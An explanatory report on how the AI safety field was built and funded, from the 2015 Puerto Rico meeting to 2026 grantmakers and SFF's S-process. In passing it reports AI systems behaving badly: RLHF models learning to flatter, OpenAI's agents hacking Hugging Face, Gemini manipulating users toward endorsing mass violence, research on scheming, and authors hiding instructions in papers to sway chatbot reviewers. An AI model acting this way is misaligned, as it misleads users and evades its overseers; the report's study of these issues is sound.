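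Defenders of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) argue that companies had strong commercial reasons to make models follow instructions and would soon have found another way. Training a model on examples of good answers partly achieves this without a reward model. If they are right, RLHF brought ChatGPT forward by months rather than many years, and gave companies a better way to steer their models. ChatGPT also gave AI safety researchers a much larger audience and real systems to study. But RLHF has not solved alignment, because a model trained to win approval can learn to flatter.

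RLHF therefore shows that safety research can advance capabilities. We can't know whether the help outweighed the harm, because that depends on how long the industry would have taken to find a substitute without the 2017 work.

The worry applies to people as well as techniques, since someone who trains in safety may end up making models more capable. Commenters on Kairos's announcement of its latest funding argued about this. One, who runs a university group, thought that accidentally training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worth it, because so few people work on safety. In a field with nine capabilities researchers and one safety researcher, adding one of each doubles the safety work but increases the capabilities work by only 11%.

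The other reader drew the opposite conclusion from the same ratio. If AI progress *needs* one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers, and high salaries mean there are plenty of people for capabilities work, then each new safety researcher makes room for nine more capabilities researchers and progress speeds up. The two readers disagree about whether companies wait for safety work before they go ahead, and neither offered evidence on that.

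### Puerto Rico, 2015

The first large attempt to build the field was a long weekend meeting in San Juan that began on 2 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run charity founded the year before, brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped to pay for the meeting. The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission.

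The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee that included the three founders of DeepMind, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. This mattered because worries about superintelligence had mostly come from outside computer science, and now people who taught and built AI were inviting others to discuss them. Participants began with law and economics and spent the early afternoons in discussion groups on the beach. The strangest question did not come up until the second evening, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with talks by Nick Bostrom, Tallinn, the computer scientist Bart Selman and Elon Musk.

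An open letter followed within days. It called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and came with a document listing possible projects in economics, law, computer security and AI itself. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers were among the signatories on 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The total later passed 8,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter*. Signing was easy because the letter asked for research without asking anyone to stop or slow down, and even a computer scientist who found talk of extinction absurd could agree that AI systems should do what people want.

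The letter did lead to funding. On 15 January Musk announced a gift of $10 million for a worldwide research programme, most of it for technical work. He said at the time that the agreement among leading AI researchers had persuaded him. The Future of Life Institute then issued a public call for research proposals and planned to distribute $6 million in the first wave. Nearly 300 applicants responded. By the start of July the institute had chosen 37 projects, about one in eight, and planned to award them about $7 million.

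The extra million came from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. One of its programme officers, Howie Lempel, read the first-round applications with help from a technical adviser, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals without funding. In May the foundation told the institute to expect at least $1 million. Its representatives sat in on the selection panel in June, and the foundation then settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged to be among the strongest.

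Open Philanthropy wanted the additional research, but it also wanted the competition to go well. This was the first formal call for AI safety proposals aimed at mainstream academics, and a good researcher whose proposal was rejected might have given up on the subject. The foundation thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere, but this did not concern it much because it was giving the money in large part for the effect on the field.

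There was also an accounting reason. The institute had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, but applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support and usually wanted the same amount each year. A one-year project costing $100,000 used that much of the first year's money and left the same amount unusable in each of the next two years, because any longer project that could have used it would also have needed first-year money. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such rule. Its staff also asked some applicants to spread short projects over more years, and many agreed.

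### What went wrong with the competition

Open Philanthropy published an unusually frank account of the competition, even though the Future of Life Institute's staff reviewed it before publication. Some applicants could not tell what kinds of research were eligible. The rules capped overheads (the share of a grant that a university takes for its general costs) at 15%, and applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their universities.

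The worst problem was probably the pressure to request small grants. Finalists heard that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, but they still had to write long applications, and several considered dropping out. Some applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the poor return on effort was one reason, though its staff never got to ask them. Staff thought it might also partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners.

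That gap looks much worse now than it did then. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on data, is the basis of every current language model. A few of the 37 projects dealt with it, including one by Fuxin Li on predicting when an image-recognition network has made a mistake. Many others studied planning, logic, formal proofs or economic theory. Open Philanthropy had said it was too early to know which directions would matter and that it hoped to see a broad range. That was a sensible aim in 2015, but researchers who already had well-funded deep learning laboratories had the least reason to fill in a long form for a small grant.

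The Future of Life Institute wanted Open Philanthropy's money, so it had a reason to make the applications sound good. Open Philanthropy found fewer very strong first-round proposals than the institute's figures had suggested. It blamed itself for a misunderstanding over the press release, and decided to have people from the relevant academic discipline check future instructions before applicants saw them.

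In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the institute another $100,000 for general support. It judged that the Puerto Rico meeting had attracted prominent people with no previous record of interest in AI safety, and that many of them seemed to take the problem more seriously afterwards. Although Open Philanthropy had attended the meeting and put money into what followed, its assessment also expressed doubts about the institute's news service and its planned campaign against investment in nuclear weapons.

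### What became of the grantees

Some of the grants look prescient. Christiano proposed to study how an AI system could do what its operator would have done if someone had asked, which is close to the problem that RLHF addresses. Ouyang wanted programs to work out what a person meant instead of taking instructions too literally. A program asked for a word that starts with "a", for example, might return just "a". Both men went on to work at OpenAI. Russell, who had a grant for systems that learn what people want by watching them, founded his Berkeley centre the following year.

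People from the meeting and the competition also wrote the field's next agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Roytburg and Miller credit it with turning philosophical worries into a technical programme. The paper set out five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising work that people cannot easily check. Amodei and Christiano were among its authors, as was Jacob Steinhardt, who had received $88,050 in 2015 for a summer programme.

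The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the money would make the Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest in its area, but the institute closed nine years later.

Christiano, Russell and Steinhardt would quite possibly have done similar work without the $7 million. All three had attended the Puerto Rico meeting before anyone announced a grant, and Russell had helped to organise it. A better test of the grants' effect would compare the recipients who had not worked on safety before with the applicants who were turned down. Outsiders can't make that comparison because the rejected proposals are confidential.

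The San Juan meeting may also have contributed to the founding of OpenAI. Musk and Ilya Sutskever both attended, and they helped to found OpenAI that December. Nobody has shown that the meeting led to this, and both men had other reasons to do it. But anyone who credits the meeting with Christiano's later research should also consider whether it contributed to the race between AI companies.

### Student groups, prizes, offices and founders

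Field-builders today start earlier in people's careers and spend far more. University AI safety groups, where students read about the subject and meet others interested in it, used to follow the model of effective altruism groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism supported them for a time but found that the model did not transfer perfectly, and hired Agustín Covarrubias to develop a separate project, which became Kairos. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* records an early grant of $886,285. Open Philanthropy later closed its own funding programme for university groups and passed most of that work to Kairos, reasoning that organisers needed more active help than a foundation could give.

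In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years, more than fifty times the earlier grant. Kairos had three staff that January and twelve by the time it announced the grant. Its Pathfinder programme, which funds student organisers and pairs them with more experienced ones, had grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Kairos planned to add regional organisers, workshops of about 30 people, an incubator for new organisations and a shared database of promising candidates, who can see their own profiles and opt out.

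The database could save people from filling in the same application repeatedly. It could also make the field more uniform, if a poor first impression at one organisation hurts a candidate's chances at others. A reader who welcomed the news worried that Kairos was taking on too many new directions at once and might be overestimating how clearly it could tell success from failure in each. That seems fair, because job placements are some help in judging a workshop but much less in judging an incubator, whose organisations may take years to produce anything.

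A prize sponsor pays only for finished work, so it can reward someone it has never heard of. Losing entrants go unpaid for their time, and all entrants have an incentive to guess what the judges like. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* lists competitions alongside workshops, fellowships and social events. Shared offices are a cheaper way to help small organisations, giving them desks and neighbours who work on similar problems. In London, the LISA offices supported an incubator run by Catalyze Impact in the winter of 2024/25. Eleven young organisations took part, and several had secured their first funding by the end.

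The newest field-building method is to search for founders. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* said that no significant project was working on most of the activities the funder wanted to support, mainly because nobody suitable had applied. Examples included policy work in neglected countries and software to protect AI models from theft. Project Tailwind responded with a public campaign, using talent scouts and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. It argues that AI needs institutions like aviation's certification authorities and accident investigators.

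Grants for AI safety are now much larger than those available to applicants in 2015. In Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the smallest tier runs from $200,000 to $2 million and pays for 9 to 18 months of testing an idea. A founding team can then ask for up to $20 million, and an organisation with a strong record for $200 million or more. Applicants don't need a registered organisation for the smallest tier, and Coefficient Giving encourages them to pay competitive salaries. It also advises would-be founders to talk first to people already working on the problem, since some founders would do more good by joining an existing team. Proposals must bear directly on catastrophic risks from AI, so much AI ethics research would not qualify.

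Organisers can now set up a new AI safety programme within days. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes the launch of a two-week course in San Francisco for people who want to found AI safety organisations. The organisers had only just received their funding and had not yet designed the course. In the first two days they got five sign-ups, three of them spam. A few days later they had 30 participants whom they considered excellent and were turning others away. This may mean that talented people are easy to find once someone offers them a place, and it certainly means that founders are starting such courses much faster than anyone could evaluate them.

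### How the ideas travel

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this activity from the outside in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), an ethnography (a study of a group based on close observation). They followed web forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions and analysed the community's writing to learn how people who share moral convictions about AI also come to share factual beliefs about it.

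The researchers argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with common values and ways of deciding what is true. The groups include effective altruists, people who study existential risk, and longtermists, who believe that influencing the distant future is a central moral task. A talk summary from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy lists the four channels that the researchers examined.

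Online forums and career advice are one channel for field-building. A student who comes to a forum with a vague worry about AI finds reading lists, arguments and people who can suggest a job. Forecasting is another channel. A published estimate of when human-level AI will arrive gives readers a date to plan around, but people can easily repeat it without the assumptions behind it. Research papers turn the community's concerns into technical problems that other computer scientists can work on. Prize competitions pay outsiders to work on questions the community has chosen. These channels reinforce each other. For example, a forecast can persuade a student to change career, and the student may then write a research paper.

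People who have come through these channels now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, which helps the community's ideas reach public debate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, presents the study as a warning about monoculture. The community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and its close networks and shared jargon make it effective but also make its members more likely to share the same mistakes.

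An ethnography of this kind is good at showing how beliefs spread, but it can't show whether they are true. Physicists also have forums, jargon and prizes, and most of them roughly agree about electrons. A consensus is healthy, rather than groupthink, if people outside the circle can check the claims and get a hearing when they find a mistake.

### The charge of insularity

The field has a reputation for being insular. The publication Transformer describes a parallel system in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving the community. Many alignment researchers put their results first on LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators say doing alignment research for a living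 is not enough.

The social ties are just as close. METR, which tests frontier models, was founded by someone from a frontier company and has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving. Christiano, whose organisation METR grew out of, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have friends or partners in the companies whose models they study. People who spoke to Transformer thought that researchers generally handled these conflicts in good faith, but outsiders cannot verify this. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been hiring, acknowledged that he was drawn to people he knew because, unlike strangers, they didn't need vetting.

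A small circle can also steer many researchers toward the same topic. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute, became very popular with newcomers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and blamed the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Researchers in language processing complained that the newcomers ignored their conferences and kept reinventing their methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on interpretability themselves, wrote in 2024 that the field attracted people because students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza." Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of this work.

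The most pointed criticism concerns scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. A group of researchers compared work on scheming with attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language, in which scientists who badly wanted the animals to talk read too much into their signs. The group noted that most papers reporting scheming come from a small set of overlapping authors who already believed that dangerous AI was near. They want stricter experiments because they consider scheming a serious possibility.

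Some specialists in the field accept part of the criticism. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, they mentioned mistakes including insularity, a lack of independent thought and too much reliance on theoretical arguments.

The usual defence of publishing without peer review is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that the three months a fast conference takes are equivalent to about three years in any other line of work. A warning about a model is not much use once the company has replaced that model. Peer review in computer science is also working badly. So many reviewers had begun delegating reviews to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, issued a statement condemning the practice. It also forbade authors from hiding instructions in their papers to win favourable reviews from chatbots. A careful discussion on the Alignment Forum may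 well be a better form of review.

Defenders can also point out that for years few people wanted to work on the subject, so those who did were bound to know one another. Academics in other fields often marry each other too, and universities have a name for the problem of finding a couple two jobs in the same town.

These are good reasons not to wait for a journal, but much weaker reasons not to seek outside review. A team can post a paper today and send it the same afternoon to two specialists who have no connection with its funder and doubt its conclusion. It can also release its data, its code and the exact questions it asked the model. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes rules that would require such sharing, along with documentation that an outsider could follow, all of which can be done in less than three months.

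## Funding: who pays, how grants are decided and what funders shape

Outside companies and governments, most AI safety researchers depend on a few donors. Coefficient Giving, the largest, expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times as much as in 2024. Other funders are also growing quickly, but they report their funding in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare.

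Funding figures may be forecasts of future giving, commitments (promises that may cover several years or depend on conditions), or payments that recipients have already received. These amounts can differ widely. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), for example, evaluators recommended that Jaan Tallinn give $34.33 million. Recipients already had $6.15 million of this, about $18.5 million was still on its way, and $9.7 million would arrive only if other people also donated.

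Funders do not always give what they forecast. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online platform for AI safety donations, the money seems not to have been given, and the plan is no longer on the fund's website. Most of the figures in this table come from the bulletin.

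| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, a private funder | $168M committed | $351M committed | over $1B expected |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors | roughly $30M or less | over $60M directed | $200M target |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for Tallinn and others | $41M | $35M | $64M, mostly recommendations |
| OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI | none listed | none | over $130M in preparation in June |
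| Nvidia, a chipmaker | none listed | none listed | computing worth $250M, pledged over five years |
| Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | none listed | $10M awarded | about $20M (estimate) |
| Alignment Project, a pooled fund led by the British government | not yet founded | £15M at launch | £27M awarded |

### Foundations and their donors

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The sums in the table cover its technical safety, security and field-building grants. In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million to this work, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

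A few very large grants account for much of the growth. The largest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up mathematical and experimental research on alignment. Of the grant, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

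Coefficient's grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of models that may be working against their users. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it in the previous four. Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, got an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

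Longview mostly advises rich donors on where to give. Its $200 million target for 2026 comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. In a later job advertisement, it said only that the year would be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Longview is also closing its fund for catastrophic risks, which anyone could give to. According to Longview, 2,171 people gave the fund $1.5 million in 2025, an average of about $690 each. Coefficient's grant to Resolution was more than 100 times that total.

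The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has grown from a single round of $2 million in 2019. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists two rounds in 2024 that total about $24 million. A chart on its homepage shows $41 million for that year, probably because the chart includes grants made outside the rounds.

### Money from AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation could become the richest funder of AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI valued the foundation's stake in the company at $130 billion. However, the foundation has given little in recent years. The non-profit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit business.

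In 2026 the foundation started a programme on "AI resilience" under Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders. OpenAI says part of it will pay for independent tests of models, industry standards and basic safety research. The rest covers biological threats, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people, so the $130 million in the table is not all for AI safety research in the usual sense. By 1 November the foundation had published no list of these grants and had no way for safety researchers to apply.

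By late September it had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes, including medical research. It had approved agreements for more than $750 million, but had paid out just under $200 million.

The leading AI companies' joint fund is much smaller, having received just over $10 million in total. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with several philanthropists, including Tallinn. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published by the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. The forum will spend what remains on narrow, urgent problems, and Manifund thinks the fund is winding down.

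Nvidia's pledge, from October 2026, is for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. If Nvidia spreads the pledge evenly, it will provide $50 million of computing a year. That is useful to researchers who can't afford to run large experiments, but it doesn't pay salaries.

Much more money may come from Anthropic's shareholders if the company sells shares to the public. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, compared the expected boom in giving to four or five Gates Foundations. He also said that Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much of this it would handle, since Anthropic's donors will each decide for themselves.

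### Governments and pooled funds

UK AISI opened the Alignment Project in July 2025. Its backers include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, foundations, and companies such as Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, according to the British government press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total. Sixty projects in eight countries won grants averaging £450,000.

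The government promised a second round for that summer. UK AISI later said on its page for *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, but gave no reason. Several members of the team that ran the first round have moved to Resolution, which may have contributed to the decision. Coefficient promised Resolution, a single new organisation, more than four times the £27 million that a coalition of governments, companies and foundations had divided among 60 projects (about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution).

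The American government funds AI safety research through AI Forge, a joint programme of DARPA (the armed forces' research agency) and the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic science. It gives one-year awards of about $1.5 million for university-led work on interpretability, control and robustness. The armed forces also paid for most computer science during the Cold War.

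Schmidt Sciences also funds mainly academics. It divided its $10 million in 2025 among 27 projects. In 2026 it joined Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm, the British research agency ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation in a call offering up to $10 million in total for research on the safety of AI agents that interact with one another. By 1 November, Schmidt had not named the winners of this call or of its two other AI safety calls that year, although it had planned to decide on those two by the end of the summer.

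### The largest funder's share

Manifund's table makes it possible to work out how concentrated the field's philanthropy is. The 2025 column adds up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient gave $409 million:

409 ÷ 566 = 72%

For 2026, Manifund expects $1 billion from Coefficient and $1,852 million from everyone on the list together:

1,000 ÷ 1,852 = 54%

Funding appears to be rapidly becoming less concentrated, but the 2026 percentage is less certain than the 2025 one. Most of the 2025 figures describe grants that funders had made or recommended. The 2026 figures are largely forecasts, and they depend on funders other than Coefficient together giving more than five times as much as in 2025. Manifund's guess for the OpenAI Foundation alone is $250 million. Without it, Coefficient's 2026 share would be 62%.

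The share for 2025 is also uncertain. Manifund reached $409 million for Coefficient by adding up the published grants of two Coefficient funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's own figure is $351 million, which would lower the share to 69%. But Coefficient's public list is incomplete, and omits the grants to Resolution and Redwood, for example.

Some money appears twice because Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants, which have a separate row. More importantly, the funders share a donor. Moskovitz, the person behind Coefficient, provided $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's main 2026 round, almost half the total, although SFF looks like an independent funder.

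Manifund's totals also exclude most government funding and what companies spend on their own safety teams, so Coefficient supplies a smaller share of all AI safety money than these percentages suggest. For researchers at non-profits, though, Coefficient's share of philanthropic funding is the one that matters.

### Open calls, invitations and regranting

An open call, or request for proposals, is the method closest to ordinary academic funding. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project's call drew more than 800 applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff judged every application on its relevance, feasibility and originality, the team's ability, and whether anyone could act on the results, then shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team had four weeks with an adviser from the institute to improve its plan and budget. Expert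 reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and about one applicant in 13 received funding.

Open calls can find people the funder has never heard of, but they take a great deal of time, most of it spent by applicants who get nothing. UK AISI's rules were also hard on small groups because it normally paid monthly in arrears, after researchers had reported on their progress. A team without savings had to find another way to cover its first salaries.

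With an invited grant, the funder approaches the grantee first. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research. Its staff search for founders and ask existing grantees to propose something bigger. This suits a funder with a clear strategy, but an applicant outside its network has little chance of an invitation. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation that planned to give up to $100 million in 2026 across all its causes, lets anyone email a proposal but doesn't reply to most of them.

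Regranting means giving chosen individuals a budget for grants they award as they see fit. On Manifund, these regrantors can fund a project within days, and anyone can read the proposals. In the first ten months of 2026, regrantors and other donors on the site gave $7 million to about 167 projects. Regrantors can back odd ideas that a committee would reject, but one person's mistakes or friendships also have more influence on who gets money. Publishing the proposals is a partial remedy at best. Resolution's grant from Coefficient also includes a small regranting budget, so some researchers will have to ask Resolution for money, even though it may be working on the same problems.

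### How SFF combines several opinions

SFF's procedure is meant to give a donor several independent opinions without handing the decision to a committee. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* (the S stands for "simulation") involves four to twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders. It works in six steps:

1. An applicant fills in one form, which also counts as a request for a quick "speculation grant".
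2. About 40 trusted people, each with $400,000 to $500,000 to give away, decide on these quick grants. Anyone who gets one is sure of a place in the main round.
3. The recommenders skim all the applications and study some of them closely.
4. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, depending on how much the applicant already has.
5. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how useful it would be to let each of them direct another dollar.
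6. A program turns the curves into grants. Everyone discusses the results and adjusts the curves, and the donor has the final say.

Suppose a donor has $900,000 and two recommenders, Ana and Ben. A laboratory, a summer school and a law clinic have applied. If *x* is the amount that somebody already has, in hundreds of thousands of dollars, the curves might be:

| | Laboratory | Summer school | Law clinic | Donor's trust |
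|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 − *x* | 6 − *x* | 0 | 9 − *x* |
| Ben | 4 − *x* | 0 | 8 − *x* | 6 − *x* |

The program sends each dollar where it has the highest value. The donor's first $300,000 goes to Ana, which lowers the value of giving her another dollar from 9 to 6, the same as Ben's. They split the rest equally, so Ana ends up with $600,000 and Ben with $300,000.

Ana gives her first $400,000 to the laboratory. After that, another dollar for the laboratory is worth the same to her as the first dollar for the summer school, so she splits the remaining $200,000 equally between them. The laboratory gets $500,000 and the summer school $100,000. Ben gives all of his $300,000 to the law clinic because even the last dollar there is worth 5 to him, while a dollar for the laboratory is never worth more than 4.

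The law clinic gets $300,000 even though Ana thinks it is worthless. An applicant needs only one keen supporter whom the donor trusts, not a majority. MIRI benefited from this in 2025, when SFF recommended $1,607,000 for it. Three recommenders in a "Freedom Track", which looked for ways to prevent concentrations of power, put forward $1,561,000 of that. The six recommenders in the main track, who included two of MIRI's leaders, put forward the other $46,000.

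SFF also adds an imaginary recommender whose curves are the average of the real recommenders' curves. This helps applicants whom many recommenders like moderately. For example, the imaginary recommender accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for the research group FAR.AI.

The donor's curves affect how the money is divided at least as much as the recommenders' curves do. In 2025 SFF expected its Freedom Track and Fairness Track to distribute $2–4 million each, but the Freedom recommenders directed $14 million and the Fairness recommenders $1.8 million. The three Fairness recommenders included Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who had compared the papers of the ethics and safety communities. Tallinn had invited both kinds of opinion, but the size of the budgets depended on how far he trusted each recommender.

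The quick grants also largely determine which applications recommenders evaluate. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026). So an applicant usually first has to convince one of about 40 people picked by Tallinn or an SFF adviser.

### Fast decisions and slow ones

Coefficient approved the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. Resolution waited six weeks for its much larger grant. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, which is fewer approvals than in the past.

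Coefficient Giving says it moves quickly because AI may transform the world within a few years and organisations take time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. This is reasonable if the timelines are right. But 12 days leave little time to ask sceptical outsiders whether pure mathematicians are likely to help with AI safety. A grantmaker in a hurry has to rely more on reputation, which is easy to check for a Fields medallist and much harder for an unknown researcher. Speed can therefore make the field even more insular.

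SFF's main round in 2026 was much slower. Applications closed on 22 April, and the recommendations came out on 30 September. One of the recommenders had already complained about the process in *SFF is very suboptimal*. SFF had asked the evaluators for 30 hours of work, which was far too little. One task was to glance at and score 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each. The recommender thought he had not read any application in full.

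The curves were also a problem because the program calculates a precise grant from a curve whether or not the recommender meant what it implies. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the recommender changed some of them after the critic objected. A recommender who may have been the same person replied that the limits made more sense in context but agreed with the rest of the criticism.

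An SFF representative replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications, and that one of the worst software faults had affected just three of them. The representative also said that speculation grants worth over $8 million had gone out in April and May to applicants who couldn't wait, and that a shorter form would attract more careless applications. The critic himself guessed that SFF's past grants had achieved more than half of what a better system could have done with the same money.

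SFF's attempt to limit how much of the money went to advocacy also caused delays. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that manages the rounds, later admitted that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty", a backlash from some evaluators and late decisions. His company had also declined to handle some applications that the evaluators wanted to fund, because it did not want to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

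Three days after announcing the grants, SFF withdrew the one for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher it had also funded in 2025. It said that his public statements were objectionable and contrary to its values. He had already received a speculation grant. The public reversal followed five months of deliberation, so a long grant process does not guarantee careful decisions.

Oliver Habryka, who helped design SFF's procedure, has created a new scheme, Lightcone Commons, that aims to use competing evaluators without the long wait. Its organisers hope to run a round every month. They expected to distribute about $45 million in the first round but had not published the results by 1 November.

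### Too few grantmakers

Manifund estimates that the equivalent of 75 full-time staff work on AI safety at Coefficient. If they commit $1 billion in 2026, they will average more than $13 million each. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps, may give away $40 million with about one full-time person. Coefficient told job candidates in 2026 that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

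An occasional SFF recommender found this shortage puzzling, because SFF hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. The recommender argued that either this works and Coefficient could do the same, or it doesn't and SFF is doing harm and should stop.

A senior Coefficient grantmaker replied that good organisations lack money for several reasons. Some want funders other than Coefficient, some could use more money but not as well as others could, and some are waiting for a busy grantmaker to reach them. Choosing among applications also takes far less time than working out what the field lacks and finding a founder. This explains why Coefficient needs experienced staff for new organisations. It explains the queue of existing grantees less well, since temporary evaluators could presumably help with renewals.

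### Whether the money buys influence

Every funder steers research by choosing what to pay for. The worry is that researchers will avoid questions whose answers might hurt their funders, or keep quiet about what they find.

Critics often point to the tobacco industry. In 1954, as evidence mounted that smoking caused lung cancer, American cigarette companies announced a committee to fund independent research on smoking and health. Much of the research it funded was sound, but a lot of it concerned other possible causes of disease, which helped the companies present the link with smoking as an open question for decades. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles. Among authors with ties to the industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 13% of the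 others.

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla apply the comparison to technology companies in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). They argue that these companies fund academics to look responsible, to influence universities and the questions scientists ask, and to find researchers who will speak up for them.

The comparison fits AI safety in one respect, which is that a company can influence a field without falsifying anything, by filling it with questions the company finds convenient. An AI company would rather have researchers look for better ways to train a model than ask whether anyone should train it.

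The comparison with tobacco fits badly in other respects. Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while the leaders of several AI companies have said publicly that theirs might kill everyone. The largest safety funders are philanthropists, not companies, and some of them want to restrict the industry. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. Barnes and Bero could rely on strong evidence that passive smoking was harmful. Nobody has comparable evidence on the risk of extinction from AI, so if company-funded researchers reached different conclusions from other researchers, that would not show which side was biased.

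OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its gift to the Alignment Project did not influence the selection of proposals and only allowed the fund to accept more of those that reviewers had already vetted. This is believable for the first round, because UK AISI had designed the call before OpenAI joined. But a fund that gets a fifth of its money from one company might hesitate to open a second round on a topic such as how to verify a halt to AI development. That hesitation would be hard to detect, and no such round has taken place.

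That project has another source of conflicting interests besides company money. Yoshua Bengio sits on its advisory board, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, is one of the grantees. Reviewers and a separate board assessed the proposals, so his advisory role doesn't show that he had any say in the award. In a small field, the people most qualified to give advice are often also the best applicants.

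Some evidence suggests that funders don't silence criticism of AI companies. In 2025 SFF recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which tracked what the companies did about safety, and $251,000 for OAISIS, a group that supports whistleblowers. After Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, Coefficient's grantmakers recommended Redwood for one of their largest grants. FAR.AI has received money from the AI Safety Fund, to which Google contributes. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) recounts that FAR.AI found Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence. Google then cut the rate at which the model complied by more than 50 percentage points.

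These cases show that grantees can criticise companies and still get funding, but not how many others kept quiet. A fault that Google can fix is also less threatening to it than a demand to stop.
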